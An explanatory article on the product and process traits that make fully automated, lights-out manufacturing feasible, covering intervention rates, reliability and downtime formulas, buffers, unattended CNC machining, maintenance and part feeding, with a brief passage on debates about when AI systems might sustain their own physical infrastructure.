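# Product and process traits that make fully automated manufacturing feasible

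## What people do in a factory, and what full automation must replace

Fully automated manufacturing is the production of goods by machines alone, with nobody on the floor to load, watch or repair them. The ambition took hold in the 1980s, when computer-controlled machine tools seemed to make round-the-clock production possible. Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, blames high costs and immature sensors for the decades of slow progress that followed. Machined metal parts, moulded plastic and circuit boards now come close, and can be made overnight in an empty hall. Clothes and wire harnesses still need many workers. It is hard to tell which group a product belongs in by looking at it.

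An industrial robot contains some parts assembled mostly by machines and others assembled mostly by hand. Fast machines place nearly all the components on the circuit boards in its controller. Its arm carries a wire harness, a bundle of cut wires with connectors on the ends. Harnesses are less intricate than circuit boards, but people assemble most of them by hand. Sundaram (2025) draws the same contrast between the two products in *The Role of Automation & Robotics in Wire Harness Assembly*. For car harnesses, an Audi engineer quoted in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Harness Automation* put the level of automation at no more than about 10% in large parts of manufacturing and assembly.

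### The jobs around the machine

Part of the explanation lies in the work that surrounds the main operation. People in a factory do at least nine kinds of it:

- loading: putting material into a machine and taking the finished piece out;
- orienting: turning a part the right way round and setting it in the right place;
- joining: fitting, screwing, plugging, welding or gluing parts together;
- inspecting: finding the bad pieces by eye, by touch or with a gauge;
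- clearing faults: freeing a jam, picking up a dropped part, restarting after a false alarm;
- changing over: switching a machine from one product to another, with new tools, new programs and new fixtures (the devices that hold a workpiece in a fixed, known position);
- replenishing: topping up screws, solder paste, cutting tools and fluids;
- repairing: servicing the machines and replacing what wears out;
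- engineering: designing the process, writing the programs, setting the schedule and deciding what to do when something unforeseen happens.

A lathe that cuts metal under computer control removes none of the nine. At Shenyang Machine Tool in north-east China, the cutting was automatic, but a workshop manager told Wu and Hong (2026), in *探访“黑灯工厂”* (a visit to "dark factories" for the news agency Xinhua), that one worker used to mind at most one or two machines and had to load and unload them by hand. Circuit-board lines have a milder form of the same problem. According to SMT007 Magazine, a trade journal for that industry, somebody or something has to load bare boards, wipe the stencil, add solder paste, refill the component feeders and take the finished boards away. A modern car factory with 1,000 robots still employs 3,000 to 5,000 people, according to *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing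 Topology* (2026).

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator leaves the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, plus the new ones of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. *Agent Manufacturing* (2026) makes a similar point about office work in factories. Each wave of automation took over physical work, sensing or local optimisation, and left people to interpret what a customer needs, reschedule after a disruption and use judgment in situations the written procedure does not cover.

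FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine controls, has automated many of the nine tasks in plants where its own robots help to make more robots. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant that opened in 2018. Robots with magnetic or vacuum grippers pick raw workpieces out of a jumble, and driverless carts carry them between processes. Machining takes place in 13 groups of cells, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots. A camera finds the workpiece and an adjustable hand grips it. If the camera fails to find it, the cell tries again instead of stopping. A large robot then holds the piece in the air while a small one removes the burrs, so nobody has to clamp it to a jig. FANUC has automated loading, orienting and much of the fault-clearing, but not visual inspection or the inspection of screws, which it calls ongoing challenges.

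Other FANUC plants have automated other jobs. FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* reports that in the motor-parts factory the company consolidated in 2024, machines swap the lathe jaws that grip the work and supply the cutting fluid. This automates some of the changing over and replenishing. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes four phases of building and rebuilding at the sheet-metal factory since 2000. The first hall, the company's first attempt at full automation, suffered from clumsy parts handling and frequent short stops. Later phases added buffer stocks, robot vision, more automatic inspection and devices that clean the bending dies. After more than two decades, the stated goal is to run "for long hours with minimal staff". Assembly is less automated. In FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, people work beside collaborative robots to put together machine-tool spindles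 and heavy units. Because FANUC sells automation and has reason to present its plants as automatic, these references to remaining staff deserve more trust than the usual factory-tour claims.

### Lights-out production, unattended runs and interventions

Lights-out production means running with no person present for a shift or longer. Trade usage is looser: IMTS, a large American manufacturing-technology show, applies the term to operations with "minimal or no continuous human intervention". It adds that most manufacturers pursue lights-out production in particular cells, not across whole plants.

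An intervention is any act by a person that a process needs to continue. An unattended run is the time a process works before a person must load, adjust, clear or repair something. If a lathe cell has 40 blanks in its rack and takes 12 minutes to machine each one, it can run for at most eight hours before somebody has to refill the rack, even if nothing goes wrong. If a metal chip jams the gripper after three hours, the unattended run lasts only three hours. Lights-out production becomes practical when unattended runs regularly last longer than the shift.

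A person can intervene without being in the building. *Cyber-Physical Digital Factory Architecture as the Enabler of Disembodied Work* (2026) proposes a factory in which machines work autonomously while they meet preset confidence and safety criteria, and otherwise hand control to a remote operator using an extended-reality headset or similar interface. At an ore-processing plant that Wu and Hong visited, inspection and cleaning robots move among the mills while staff direct the whole process from a control room two kilometres away. In both cases the floor is unstaffed, but the process may run for only minutes between human interventions. Measuring how much human labour a process needs therefore means counting interventions, both on site and remote. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory argues in *Physical AI* (2026) that lights-out operation shifts human work to supervision,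 maintenance and exception handling, and that the cost of this work becomes one of the plant's main economic variables.

Claims about famous dark factories need the same care. IMTS reports that FANUC has run a lights-out factory since 2001, makes about 50 robots a day there and leaves production unsupervised for up to 30 days. FANUC itself more modestly describes unmanned machining for long hours, "including nights and weekends". Its Tsukuba plant controls temperature and humidity partly to prevent heatstroke, which suggests that people work there.

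### One night alone and years alone

A factory that runs unattended overnight depends on the day shift to fill the racks, fit fresh tools and empty the chip bins in the evening. If a machine stops at 2 a.m., the firm loses a few hours of output until somebody fixes it in the morning. With larger stores of material and tools, people can do this work less often, though still by hand and in bigger batches. IMTS reports that in some cells people come only weekly or monthly to change tools or replenish material.

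Running a factory unattended for years, rather than for a night, adds the jobs of maintaining, repairing and replacing machines. Bearings wear, seals leak, cameras drift out of alignment, and eventually whole machines need replacing. Software for predicting such failures exists, but according to Singh, the industry mostly runs it in pilot projects. Many of the installations are dashboards that display a machine's condition but can't act on it, so a person has to monitor them. Even a plant that repaired itself would need spare parts, so it would depend on the factories that make its capital goods, the machines and equipment used to make other goods.

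The longer horizon matters for whether AI could sustain itself without people. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with their chips, power plants and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if all humans died. Just to keep running, such a population would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace all of its physical infrastructure. Running a factory unattended overnight, however often, doesn't demonstrate this ability, because people return to work after each night shift.

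In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI could do without people. Cotra thinks this self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. He argues that a robot may do 99% of a job and still need a person on site for the remaining 1%, and that these sites are scattered across mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world. He suspects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work and keep people on because machines sometimes break. Cotra replies that robots with general skills would take over the remaining tasks, either by being trained on the valuable ones or by reading the manual and improving through trial and error. Much of the disagreement is about repair and fault-clearing,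 which are among the factory jobs that vary most from one occasion to the next.

### Can a machine do it, can it do it reliably, and does it pay?

People often confuse three kinds of feasibility when they argue about automation. Technical feasibility means a machine can do the task at all. Reliable feasibility means it can keep doing the task with interventions rare enough that people can leave it unattended. Economic feasibility means the machine costs less than employing people at current wages.

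Humanoid robots can do some production-line tasks, but doing them reliably is harder. At a device factory in Nanchang, four humanoids pick up and place parts in a cycle of about 18 seconds, with a success rate above 98.5%, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Assembly Magazine reports that a humanoid at the battery maker CATL plugs in flexible harness connectors with a success rate of over 99%, at about the pace of a skilled worker. An 18-second cycle means 200 attempts an hour, and at 98.5% three of those fail. If each failure needed a person, the line would run unattended for an average of 20 minutes at a time. IIoT World reports that another humanoid, AGIBOT's G2, worked on an electronics line for 140 hours with a 99.9% success rate. At the same pace of 200 attempts an hour, it would still fail about once every five hours, which is less than one shift.

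These calculations assume that every failure needs a person to fix it. But a robot can sometimes recover by itself, for example by picking up a part it dropped or, as at Tsukuba, by repeating a camera search. Whether a machine can be left alone depends on the share of failures it cannot recover from, which a success rate does not measure.

Reliability also feeds into cost. *Physical AI* proposes a measure that joins the two, the cost per valid output:

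$$c = \frac{C}{p}$$

Here $C$ is the average cost of an attempt, including interventions and recovery, and $p$ is the fraction of attempts that give a good result. Suppose a robot's attempts cost 5 cents each in machine time, $p = 0.985$, and each failure takes two minutes of a worker who costs $30 an hour. Each intervention then costs $1, which adds 1.5 cents to the average attempt. This makes $C$ 6.5 cents and the cost per good unit 6.5 / 0.985, or about 6.6 cents. The failures raise the cost by almost a third, and nearly all of the increase comes from the worker's time rather than lost output.

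Evidence is mixed on whether humanoid robots are worth their cost. The Chinese manufacturer UBTech said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker, which MERICS, a German research institute on China, takes as a sign of an early, prototype phase. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* reports that Agility Robotics' Digit, which carries bins of parts at a Schaeffler factory, costs about as much as human labour, but moving bins is easier than most jobs on the list. Lee points out that humanoids also compete with simpler machines. If a cheap fixed robot can do 90% of a task, a firm will often buy that robot and pay a person to set the box of parts beside it.

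The number of people on a line is therefore weak evidence of what machines cannot do. People may be there because no machine can manage the task, because the machine stops too often, or because wages are low. The reason hardly matters to most firms, but it matters a great deal to an AI population with no people to hire, because there would be no wages to compare with the cost of machines. The machines would still use energy, materials and the time of other machines.

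### The traits, and a rule to test

Seven product and process traits affect the answers to these questions. For each, the table gives a product that suits automation and one that does not.

| Trait | What it means | Suitable product | Difficult product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable process | The same input gives the same result, and wear follows a known course | Injection-moulded plastic part | Worn machine in for repair |
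| Known position | Each part reaches the machine in a known place and orientation | Circuit board with components fed from reels | Assembly that uses springs from a tangled heap |
| Rigidity | Parts keep their shape when a gripper moves them | Machined metal bracket | Wire harness |
| Continuous material | Material runs through the machine without a break | Woven cloth | Sewn shirt |
| Easy fits | Parts go together with generous clearance and little force | Plastic casing that snaps shut | Machine-tool spindle |
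| Volume and variety | Many identical units between changes of product | Electric razor | One-off replacement gear |
| Product design | Parts are few, and easy to feed and join | Appliance assembled in layers from above | Car interior fitted through the door openings |

Engineers and trade writers usually summarize this as a rule that automation suits high volume, little variety and rigid parts. IMTS considers lights-out operations most effective for "high-volume, low-variation production". Singh finds that the convincing results come mostly from the same kind of production, such as a machining cell that makes one part for weeks. The rule includes rigidity because of products like the harness, whose wires change shape whenever a robot picks them up.

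The rule is a hypothesis here, and the evidence for it is limited because it records where firms have chosen to invest. Those choices may reflect the price of automation more than any limit on what machines can do. Singh also notes that companies with long, predictable demand earn back the cost of unattended equipment, while job shops with short runs rarely do. If the rule describes a physical limit, single parts should not run overnight without staff, stiff products made by the million should need few workers, and soft materials should need many. Yet looms have long woven yarn, one of the limpest materials factories handle, with very little help from people.

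## Predictable processes: how long a machine can run before it needs help

For automation, a process is predictable if it rarely needs an intervention, measured per hour or per thousand pieces. Clearing a jammed screw or replacing a worn bearing counts as an intervention, but variation that the machine handles itself does not. A lathe whose cutting edge wears steadily can therefore be very predictable if its controller corrects for the wear, while a screw feeder that jams twice a day without warning is unpredictable even if it works perfectly the rest of the time.

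Speed is separate from predictability and often works against it. Assembly Magazine gives the example of a machine that assembles a five-part product at 50 units a minute. It uses 250 parts a minute, so if five parts in every 10,000 cause a jam, it stops every eight minutes on average. At a tenth of the speed, with the same parts, it would average 80 minutes between jams. Precision, the closeness of each piece to its intended size, is also separate from predictability, because a very precise process can still drift out of tolerance within a few hours.

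Cutting Tool Engineering's *Grow in the dark* (2009), written by a manager at an automation supplier, lists questions for a shop to ask before it removes the operator: whether the process needs constant adjustment, how often somebody has to restart, clean or measure it, and whether anyone can run it or only one particular person. If only one machinist can keep a lathe within tolerance, adding a robot to load it makes things worse, because it removes the person who kept solving the recurring problem.

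### The chance of an undisturbed run

Suppose that a station on a production line stops at an average rate of $\lambda$ times an hour, and that a stop is equally likely at any moment. Divide a run of $T$ hours into short intervals of length $\Delta$. The station has a chance of about $1 - \lambda\Delta$ of getting through one interval, and $(1 - \lambda\Delta)^{T/\Delta}$ of getting through all of them. As the intervals shrink, this approaches $e^{-\lambda T}$. If the line has $n$ such stations, and a stop at any of them needs a person, the chance that nobody has to come is the product of the $n$ separate chances:

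$$P = e^{-n\lambda T}$$

If a line has 20 stations that each stop once in 200 hours, then over an eight-hour shift $n\lambda T$ is 20 × 8 / 200 = 0.8, and $P$ is about 45%. The line stops once every ten hours on average, which is longer than the shift, yet more than half of all shifts need somebody to step in. For a 95% chance of an undisturbed shift, each station could stop only once in about 3,100 hours, or four months of continuous running. A single station that stops once in 200 hours has a 96% chance. This partly explains why manufacturers run separate cells unattended long before they try it with whole lines.

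The formula depends on a constant stop rate. Jones, Pettitt and Kaloo, in *Automatic Assembly Design Project 1968/9*, used the same exponential model to plan an assembly machine for electrical switch parts at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England. They pointed out that the rate stays constant only if planned maintenance replaces components before they wear out. Otherwise stops become more frequent as the machine ages, and last month's average stop rate underestimates next month's.

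Multiplying the chances also requires the stations to fail independently. A dip in the power supply can stop ten of them at once, and a bad batch of screws can jam every station that uses them. For the same average rate of stops, shared causes bunch the stops together, so more nights pass undisturbed than the formula predicts, but the remaining nights have more stops.

Longer runs are much harder. A line with a 95% chance of finishing any one shift without stopping would still stop about 56 times in a year of continuous running.

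### Faulty parts

Most stops on assembly machines are caused by the parts being assembled. Assembly Magazine names feeding jams as the most common cause of downtime and treats breakdowns of the machine itself as a lesser one. The difference is large in the Cranfield figures. From data on other complex equipment, Jones and colleagues expected their machine to break down once in 90 to 200 hours. They also expected 1% of its parts to be faulty, and eight of its stations would each feed a part every four seconds. If every faulty part stopped a station, somebody would have to clear a jam after every 50 seconds of running, on average.

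Geoffrey Boothroyd, the engineer who wrote *Assembly Automation and Product Design* (2005), has a simple model for the time lost this way. It applies to an indexing machine, which Boothroyd defines as one that moves all the work carriers at the same moment, so that a stop at any station stops everything. The fraction of time lost is

$$D = \frac{mnxT}{t + mnxT}$$

where

- $n$ is the number of stations, each feeding one part per cycle;
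- $x$ is the fraction of parts that are faulty;
- $m$ is the fraction of faulty parts that stop the machine;
- $T$ is now the average time to clear a stop;
- $t$ is the cycle time, the time between finished assemblies while the machine runs.

In each cycle the machine receives $n$ parts. On average, $nx$ of these are faulty and $mnx$ cause a stop. Each stop lasts $T$, so an average cycle takes $t + mnxT$, and $D$ is the share of that time lost to stops. With $m$ = 0.5, $n$ = 10, $x$ = 0.01, $T$ = 30 seconds and $t$ = 6 seconds, the machine loses 1.5 seconds for every 6 seconds it works, or 20% of its total time.

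The same result follows from a more general formula that Gershwin (2016), in *Single-part-type, multiple stage systems*, a lecture at MIT, credits to Buzacott. If machine $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of failing during one operation, and a chance $r_i$ of being back in service within one operation's time once it is down, a line with no storage between machines produces this fraction of its full output:

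$$E = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_i p_i/r_i}$$

If $p_i = mx$ and $r_i = t/T$ for all $n$ stations, then $E = 1 - D$. Buzacott's version covers both breakdowns and bad parts, so an engineer can add the two together.

A factory can tolerate 20% downtime if a person is standing by. But the machine in the example stops once every 20 cycles, or about 190 times a shift. If it runs unattended overnight, $T$ rises from 30 seconds to the time until morning, so the machine makes about 20 assemblies and then stands idle for the rest of the night. For a 95% chance of running for eight hours without a stop, the share of faulty parts would have to fall from one in 100 to about two in a million.

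One large user of assembly machines told the Cranfield team that halving a 1% defect rate typically added 50% to the price of parts, and cutting it to 0.1% added 150%. These prices are more than half a century old, and modern moulding and stamping do better. But the 150% premium was for a tenfold improvement, and the unattended machine needs one of nearly five thousandfold. A feeder that rejects bad parts before they reach the station would lower $m$. Jones and colleagues had doubts about automatic inspection, because it slows the feed and because it is rarely possible to define everything that makes a part good. People who assemble by hand inspect parts as they go and just reach for another if one is bad.

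Downtime is a poor guide to how long a machine can run before it needs help. The five-part machine in Assembly Magazine, which takes two minutes to restart after each jam, loses 20% of its time, the same as the machine in Boothroyd's example, but needs a person only a quarter as often. Harkins (2026), in *Measuring Manufacturing Effectiveness*, warns that operators often dismiss short interruptions as resets or nuisance stops and record them inconsistently. The usual efficiency calculation, as Assembly Magazine describes it, also excludes scheduled stops such as maintenance. A line can therefore have a high efficiency figure and still need somebody beside it all day.

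### Buffers between stations

A buffer is a small store of half-finished pieces between two stations. If station 4 jams, station 5 keeps working on the pieces in the buffer between them, and station 3 keeps sending pieces into the buffer before station 4. If the jam continues, station 5 eventually runs out of pieces and is "starved", while station 3 runs out of room and is "blocked".

Buffers between machines can raise a line's output a great deal. A machine that runs for 100 operations on average and then needs the time of ten operations for repair would work 91% of the time on its own. Ten such machines in a line with no buffers produce only half of their full output, by Buzacott's formula. Unlimited buffers would bring the line back to 91%. With real buffers, output falls in between. Gershwin notes that no simple formula gives the result, so engineers simulate the line or use approximations.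 Manufacturers also have to pay for the floor space, conveyors and unfinished stock that buffers require.

Whitney (2004), also in an MIT lecture, advises engineers to concentrate on the buffers just before and after the slowest station, although it is often hard to tell which station that is. A full buffer can be as harmful as an empty one, so the best state is half full. Yeates (1975), in *Development of Techniques to Predict Production Line Efficiency*, examined the stoppage logs of a British Leyland line that built bodies for the Marina car and found that the line's design caused more of the inefficiency than unreliable equipment did.

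Buffers help an empty factory less than these figures suggest, because they don't clear jams. A simulation at Cranfield showed little gain from storing more than seven pieces between stations. Buffers would limit the losses from bad parts to 23%, compared with the 37.5% that Boothroyd's formula gives for the same machine without them (if every bad part causes a stop). But seven pieces at four seconds each last only 28 seconds, about the 30 seconds the team allowed for an attendant to remove a jammed part. To keep the line running through an eight-hour night after a jam, each buffer would have to hold 7,200 pieces.

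Gershwin asks whether a factory should prefer short, frequent stops or long, rare ones when the total downtime is the same. On a line with buffers, short, frequent stops are better because the buffers can absorb them. On an unattended line, long, rare stops are better because every stop lasts until somebody arrives. Stops that the machine clears by itself within seconds are an exception, because the buffer covers the delay.

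### Machining metal overnight

Metal cutting suits unattended work partly because the machine takes in few parts. A CNC (computer numerical control) machine tool may spend ten minutes or an hour doing several operations on one blank, whereas an assembly machine may take in hundreds of parts a minute. But a machine tool's operator does more than load it, so a machine running alone overnight has to take over the operator's watching, listening and handling at six points.

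Predictable machining starts with clamping. A robot sets the blank in a chuck or vice, and hydraulic pressure closes the jaws with the same force every time. Many fixtures blow air through small holes in the surface the blank rests on. If the air escapes too freely, the blank is not lying flat, often because a metal chip is underneath, and the machine does not start.

Tools also wear down and break. The controller adds up the minutes each tool has spent cutting and retires it at a set limit. It can also monitor the power the spindle motor draws, which tends to rise as the edge gets blunt and may drop suddenly when a tool snaps. Between operations, the machine checks the tool's length by touching its tip against a sensor or moving it through a laser beam. If the tool is too short, it has broken. Wear is still a subject of research. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence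 reasoning in CNC machining* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, combines monitoring with a large language model.

Detecting a worn tool is of little use without a replacement available, so the tool magazine holds duplicates. Suppose a cell has 40 blanks to machine overnight, each blank needs four minutes of drilling, and a drill lasts for an hour of cutting. One drill can do 15 blanks, so the magazine needs three. With duplicates, a part that needs 20 different tools can fill a large magazine. Cutting Tool Engineering describes one lathe with room for 180 tools.

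The machine also has to measure each part. A touch probe in the spindle locates the blank before the cut and checks important dimensions afterwards. If a diameter is a few thousandths of a millimetre too large, the controller shifts the tool's programmed position (its offset) by the same amount for the next piece.

Chips pile up as the machine cuts, and long, stringy ones wrap around the tool or get between the gripper and the part. Shops choose cutting edges and feed rates that break the chips into short pieces, which coolant flushes away and a conveyor carries off. They also top up and filter the coolant automatically. A sales engineer quoted in *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (Wheeler, 2015) calls a good chip-removal system the one thing a machining shop can't do without.

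When a check fails and there is no automatic remedy, the machine should stop safely: withdraw the tool, stop the spindle, keep hold of the part and send a message. A well-designed cell then continues with any work it can still do, such as the next job in a pallet queue.

| Step | What it catches | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping | Missing or badly seated blank | Blank that slips in a heavy cut; thin part that springs out of shape on release |
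| Wear and breakage checks | Gradual wear; snapped tool | Small chip in the edge; damage done before the next check |
| Spare tools | Worn or broken tool | Bad material that ruins each spare in turn |
| Probing | Misplaced blank; slow drift in size | Cracks and poor finish; errors that the probe shares with the machine |
| Chip and coolant removal | Ordinary build-up | Tangled chips; blocked filter or pump |
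| Safe stopping | Damage spreading to later parts | The lost hours; false alarms |

A failure in one row can also cause a problem in another. A chip on a finished surface gives the probe a false reading, the controller adjusts the tool when no correction was needed, and the next piece is bad. Carefully written programs therefore reject implausible readings and measure again. If a limit is too tight, a false alarm stops production for the night, just as a broken tool would.

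Most published figures show how long such cells can run unattended, not how long they actually ran over a month of nights. At the gear plant described in Cutting Tool Engineering, a robot feeds two lathes from tubs of up to 300 rough forgings, and a gauge checks every part and sends offsets to the lathes. The customer asked for up to two hours of unattended operation. At about two minutes a part, a full tub holds about ten hours of work, and the article says that a whole shift is possible. The operator still comes back for manual checks and to replace cutting inserts, so the supply of forgings probably didn't limit the run. Another installation in the article runs unattended for up to four hours. A third makes spare parts that take from minutes to hours to machine, and its conveyors hold enough work for one shift.

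Bigger claims come with even less detail. People's Daily Online's *「ダークファクトリー」を訪ねて AIが支える中国の24時間連続スマート製造* (2026), a report on a visit to the Shenyang machine-tool works, describes more than ten large machining centres running at ten at night with hardly anyone in sight. The article reports that the hall can run for 24 hours but doesn't give the number of stops. A count of interventions over several months would be much better evidence than a visit on one evening.

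### Maintenance and its limits

*Improvement of Preventive Maintenance Planning of an Automobile Shaft Manufacturer* (Wongjirattikarn, 2012) reports that better preventive maintenance at a Thai maker of car shafts cut the average repair from 226 minutes to 121. Overall equipment effectiveness, an index that combines uptime, speed and quality, rose from 87% to 92%. But the average time between failures rose only from 46.5 hours to 48.5. By the formula for an undisturbed run, that increases the chance of getting through an eight-hour shift without a breakdown from 84% to 85%. The programme succeeded in a factory with repair staff, but it would have made almost no difference to an unattended one. Harkins says that cutting repair time often brings faster gains than trying to eliminate failures, which is sensible advice for factories that have people to do the repairs.

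Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings, such as vibration, temperature or motor current, to estimate when a component will fail. If the estimate is good, a mechanic can replace a worn bearing during the day shift, before it fails overnight. The number of visits may hardly change, but scheduling them for staffed hours is most of the benefit for lights-out production. Predictive maintenance is much less useful to a factory that must run for years without mechanics.

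The method works only for failures that give warning, as bearing failures usually do. A misshapen screw gives no warning, and bad parts like it cause more stops on assembly machines than worn bearings do. False alarms are another drawback. If software checks each of 20 stations once an hour and wrongly reports a fault in 1% of the checks, it raises 1.6 false alarms per eight-hour shift, twice the number of real stops on the 20-station line above.

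Much of this software still only reports a machine's condition. Singh points out that to act on that condition at night, the software would need a control loop back to the machine, data standards shared by different makers' equipment, and managers willing to let a model order a tool change with nobody watching. A machine can already change a tool from its magazine, but it cannot replace a spindle bearing, even with early warning.

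### Precise but drifting, crude but steady

A shop might have a lathe that turns bearing seats to within 5 micrometres of the intended diameter, and a saw that cuts steel bars to within half a millimetre of the intended length. The saw is a hundred times coarser. Which machine could the shop leave unattended for longer?

Engineers measure how comfortably a process fits inside its tolerance with the index $C_{pk}$:

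$$C_{pk} = \frac{d}{3\sigma}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the average size to the nearer tolerance limit, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, the typical scatter from piece to piece. According to Wheeler's article, the American automation builder Midwest Engineering Systems wants a value above 1.67 before it considers a machine fit for continuous operation. At that value, about one piece in a million is out of tolerance. If the lathe has a scatter of 1 micrometre and the saw a scatter of 0.1 millimetres, both start at 1.67.

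Now suppose tool wear shifts the lathe's average diameter by 0.05 micrometres per piece. After 60 pieces, or two hours at two minutes a piece, the average is 3 micrometres off, $C_{pk}$ has fallen to 0.67, and more than 2% of the pieces being made are bad. After 100 pieces, half are bad. The blade of the saw wears too, but this hardly affects the length of the bars, and weeks later the saw's $C_{pk}$ may still be 1.67. The lathe is far more precise, but the saw is more predictable because it needs fewer interventions. A single morning's capability test would not show this difference.

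A process can run unattended even if the same input doesn't always give the same result, provided that a machine can measure the drift and correct it in time. The gear lathes described in Cutting Tool Engineering needed frequent offsets for tool wear, but the article treats the process as stable because the part was a mature design that the company had turned for years. Once an automatic gauge supplied the offsets, a person no longer had to correct the drift.

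Correcting the machine from gauge measurements works only for steady drift. If the scatter between pieces is random, a controller that corrects each piece by the full error of the last one doubles the variance. Controllers therefore average several measurements or correct by only part of the error. If the size jumps without warning, as when the tool's edge chips, the gauge detects the change only after the affected piece is made, and the machine can only change the tool or stop.

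The gauge and the machine tool also drift, but more slowly. Guideways wear, and the frame expands as it warms up. Shagluf, Longstaff and Fletcher (2015), in *Derivation of a Cost Model to Aid Management of CNC Machine Tool*, describe two ways of managing the accuracy of machine tools: run them until they fail, or calibrate and monitor them periodically. A calibrated lathe may work unattended for many nights, but somebody still has to check it against a reference that has not drifted. The saw needs that check far less often. It is more likely to stop because a bent bar sticks in the feeder or a bar lies a few centimetres from where the gripper closes.

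## Known position: feeding parts to machines, from loose screws to circuit boards

Part presentation means delivering a part to a machine in a known position and orientation, and doing it well lets a factory use a simpler robot. If every steel bar arrives in the same place, a robot that loads bars into a saw only has to move to a fixed point, close its gripper and lift. If the bars lie in a heap, the robot also needs a camera, software that works out each bar's position and orientation, a way to grasp one bar without hitting the others, and a procedure for when any of this fails.

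Six numbers describe where a rigid part is: three for its position and three for the way it is turned. Together they make up its pose. Whitney (2004), in *Assembly Workstation Design Issues*, treats assembly as the gradual removal of uncertainty about these numbers. Whitney lists seven sources of error between a part's storage place and the point where it joins the product: the part itself, its seat in the jig, the jig's location, the robot's accuracy, the seat of the tool on the arm, the grip, and the computer model used to program the robot. The total error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

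$$\Sigma = \sqrt{A^2 + B^2 + \dots + G^2}$$

If each error is 0.05 mm, the total is about 0.13 mm. But if the part can slide 2 mm in its jig, the total is about 2 mm, and a robot ten times as accurate would barely reduce it.

In a well-ordered factory, a machine may need hardly any sensors. *Geometry and Part Feeding*, by van der Stappen, Berretty and colleagues, explains how a gripper with two flat jaws can turn a flat part to a known angle without sensors. When the jaws squeeze the part, it rotates until it settles in one of a few stable positions. The gripper then turns by a calculated angle and squeezes again, reducing the possible positions until only one remains, or several that look the same because the part is symmetrical. Long, thin parts need only a few squeezes, while nearly round ones may need many.

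Many factories lose track of a part's position and orientation after making it. When an injection mould opens, every part is in a known place, but the machine then drops them all into a bin. Bins are cheap and hold a lot, while trays that keep parts in order take up space and have to go back to the supplier empty. When parts arrive in a bin, the customer's factory has to work out the position and orientation of each one again.

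### How a bowl feeder puts loose parts in order

The traditional machine for this job is the vibratory bowl feeder, a metal bowl with a track that spirals up its inside wall. The bowl shakes in such a way that the parts creep up the track. On the way up, they meet a series of obstacles, which Sprovieri (2023) describes in *Tips for Tooling Feeder Bowls*:

1. The track narrows until the parts travel in single file, and a wiper knocks off any part riding on top of another.
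2. Steps, ramps and blades turn parts that are nearly in the right orientation.
3. Parts that are still the wrong way round fall through a gap in the track, back into the bowl. Correctly oriented parts pass over the gap.
4. Rails close in around the remaining parts so that they can't turn again before the machine picks them up.

An ordinary bowl relies on the shape of the parts to orient them and has no sensors that detect orientation, so its builder begins by dropping a handful of parts on a table to see how they come to rest. Sprovieri calls the craft a "black art" and puts the average building time at 40 hours, with up to 300 for a complicated bowl. If the customer changes supplier and the new parts differ slightly, the bowl may stop working properly.

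Walla Walla University's *Care & Feeding of Machines* (2004) defines the orienting efficiency $E$ as output flow divided by input flow, which is the fraction of parts reaching the selecting devices that leave in the right orientation. For example, a flat block with a groove across its top near one end can travel along the track with either side up and either end first, so it has four orientations. If all four are equally likely and the bowl rejects the three wrong ones, $E$ is 0.25, and a block makes four trips up the track on average. If the block had a groove near each end on both sides, every orientation would be correct and $E$ would be 1.

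Efficiency limits the feed rate. Knowt's *7c. DFA Exercise for High Speed Automatic Assembly*, a set of course notes from Queen's University Belfast, gives the maximum number of parts a minute as

$$F_m = \frac{1500E}{l}$$

where $l$ is the length of the part in millimetres. The 1,500 corresponds to parts moving along the track at 25 mm a second. If they travel nose to tail, $1500/l$ of them reach the selecting devices each minute, and a fraction $E$ get through. The cost of feeding one part is

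$$C_f = \frac{60}{F}\,C_r R_f$$

Here $F$ is the number of parts the feeder actually delivers each minute, $R_f$ is the cost per second of a standard feeder, and $C_r$ is the cost of this feeder relative to a standard one.

If the block above is 30 mm long, a standard feeder can deliver 12.5 blocks a minute at $E$ = 0.25. This is just more than the 12 a minute used by a machine that needs one every five seconds. The feeder costs 0.03 cents a second, so each block costs 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 cents to feed. The symmetrical block would cost the same, because the machine would still use only 12 a minute and the feeder would be idle most of the time.

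Orienting efficiency matters most on fast machines. If the machine speeds up to a block every two seconds, the symmetrical block still needs only one feeder and costs 0.06 cents to feed. The asymmetrical block now needs three feeders, which raises its feeding cost to 0.18 cents and gives the line three places to jam instead of one.

### Parts that a bowl cannot feed

These costs are so small that poor orienting efficiency seldom determines whether a factory automates. A part no feeder can orient matters much more. Boothroyd Dewhurst's *Automatic Assembly*, a tutorial for cost-estimating software, analyses a product with eight parts: two nuts, two washers, two screws, a bearing housing and a round plate. The target is one assembly every two seconds. A single bowl can supply up to 122 nuts a minute, which implies an orienting efficiency of about 0.7 under the feed-rate formula.

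The plate is hard to feed automatically because its two holes must line up with the nuts, but its outline is a plain circle, so a bowl feeder can't use the edge to align the holes. The software assigns the plate to workers, who take 8.56 seconds to place each one, so the line needs five of them to keep up. Placing the plate costs 7.1 cents, compared with 0.14 cents for both nuts together.

The tutorial then describes trimming the plate's edges, without affecting its function, so that its outline shows the direction of the holes. A feeder can orient the plate by this outline, so the five workers are no longer needed. The assembly cost of the whole product falls from 22 cents to less than a tenth of that on the same type of machine. Removing parts altogether would save even more equipment because every part needs its own feeding device and workhead, as Machine Design's *Design For Assembly*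 points out.

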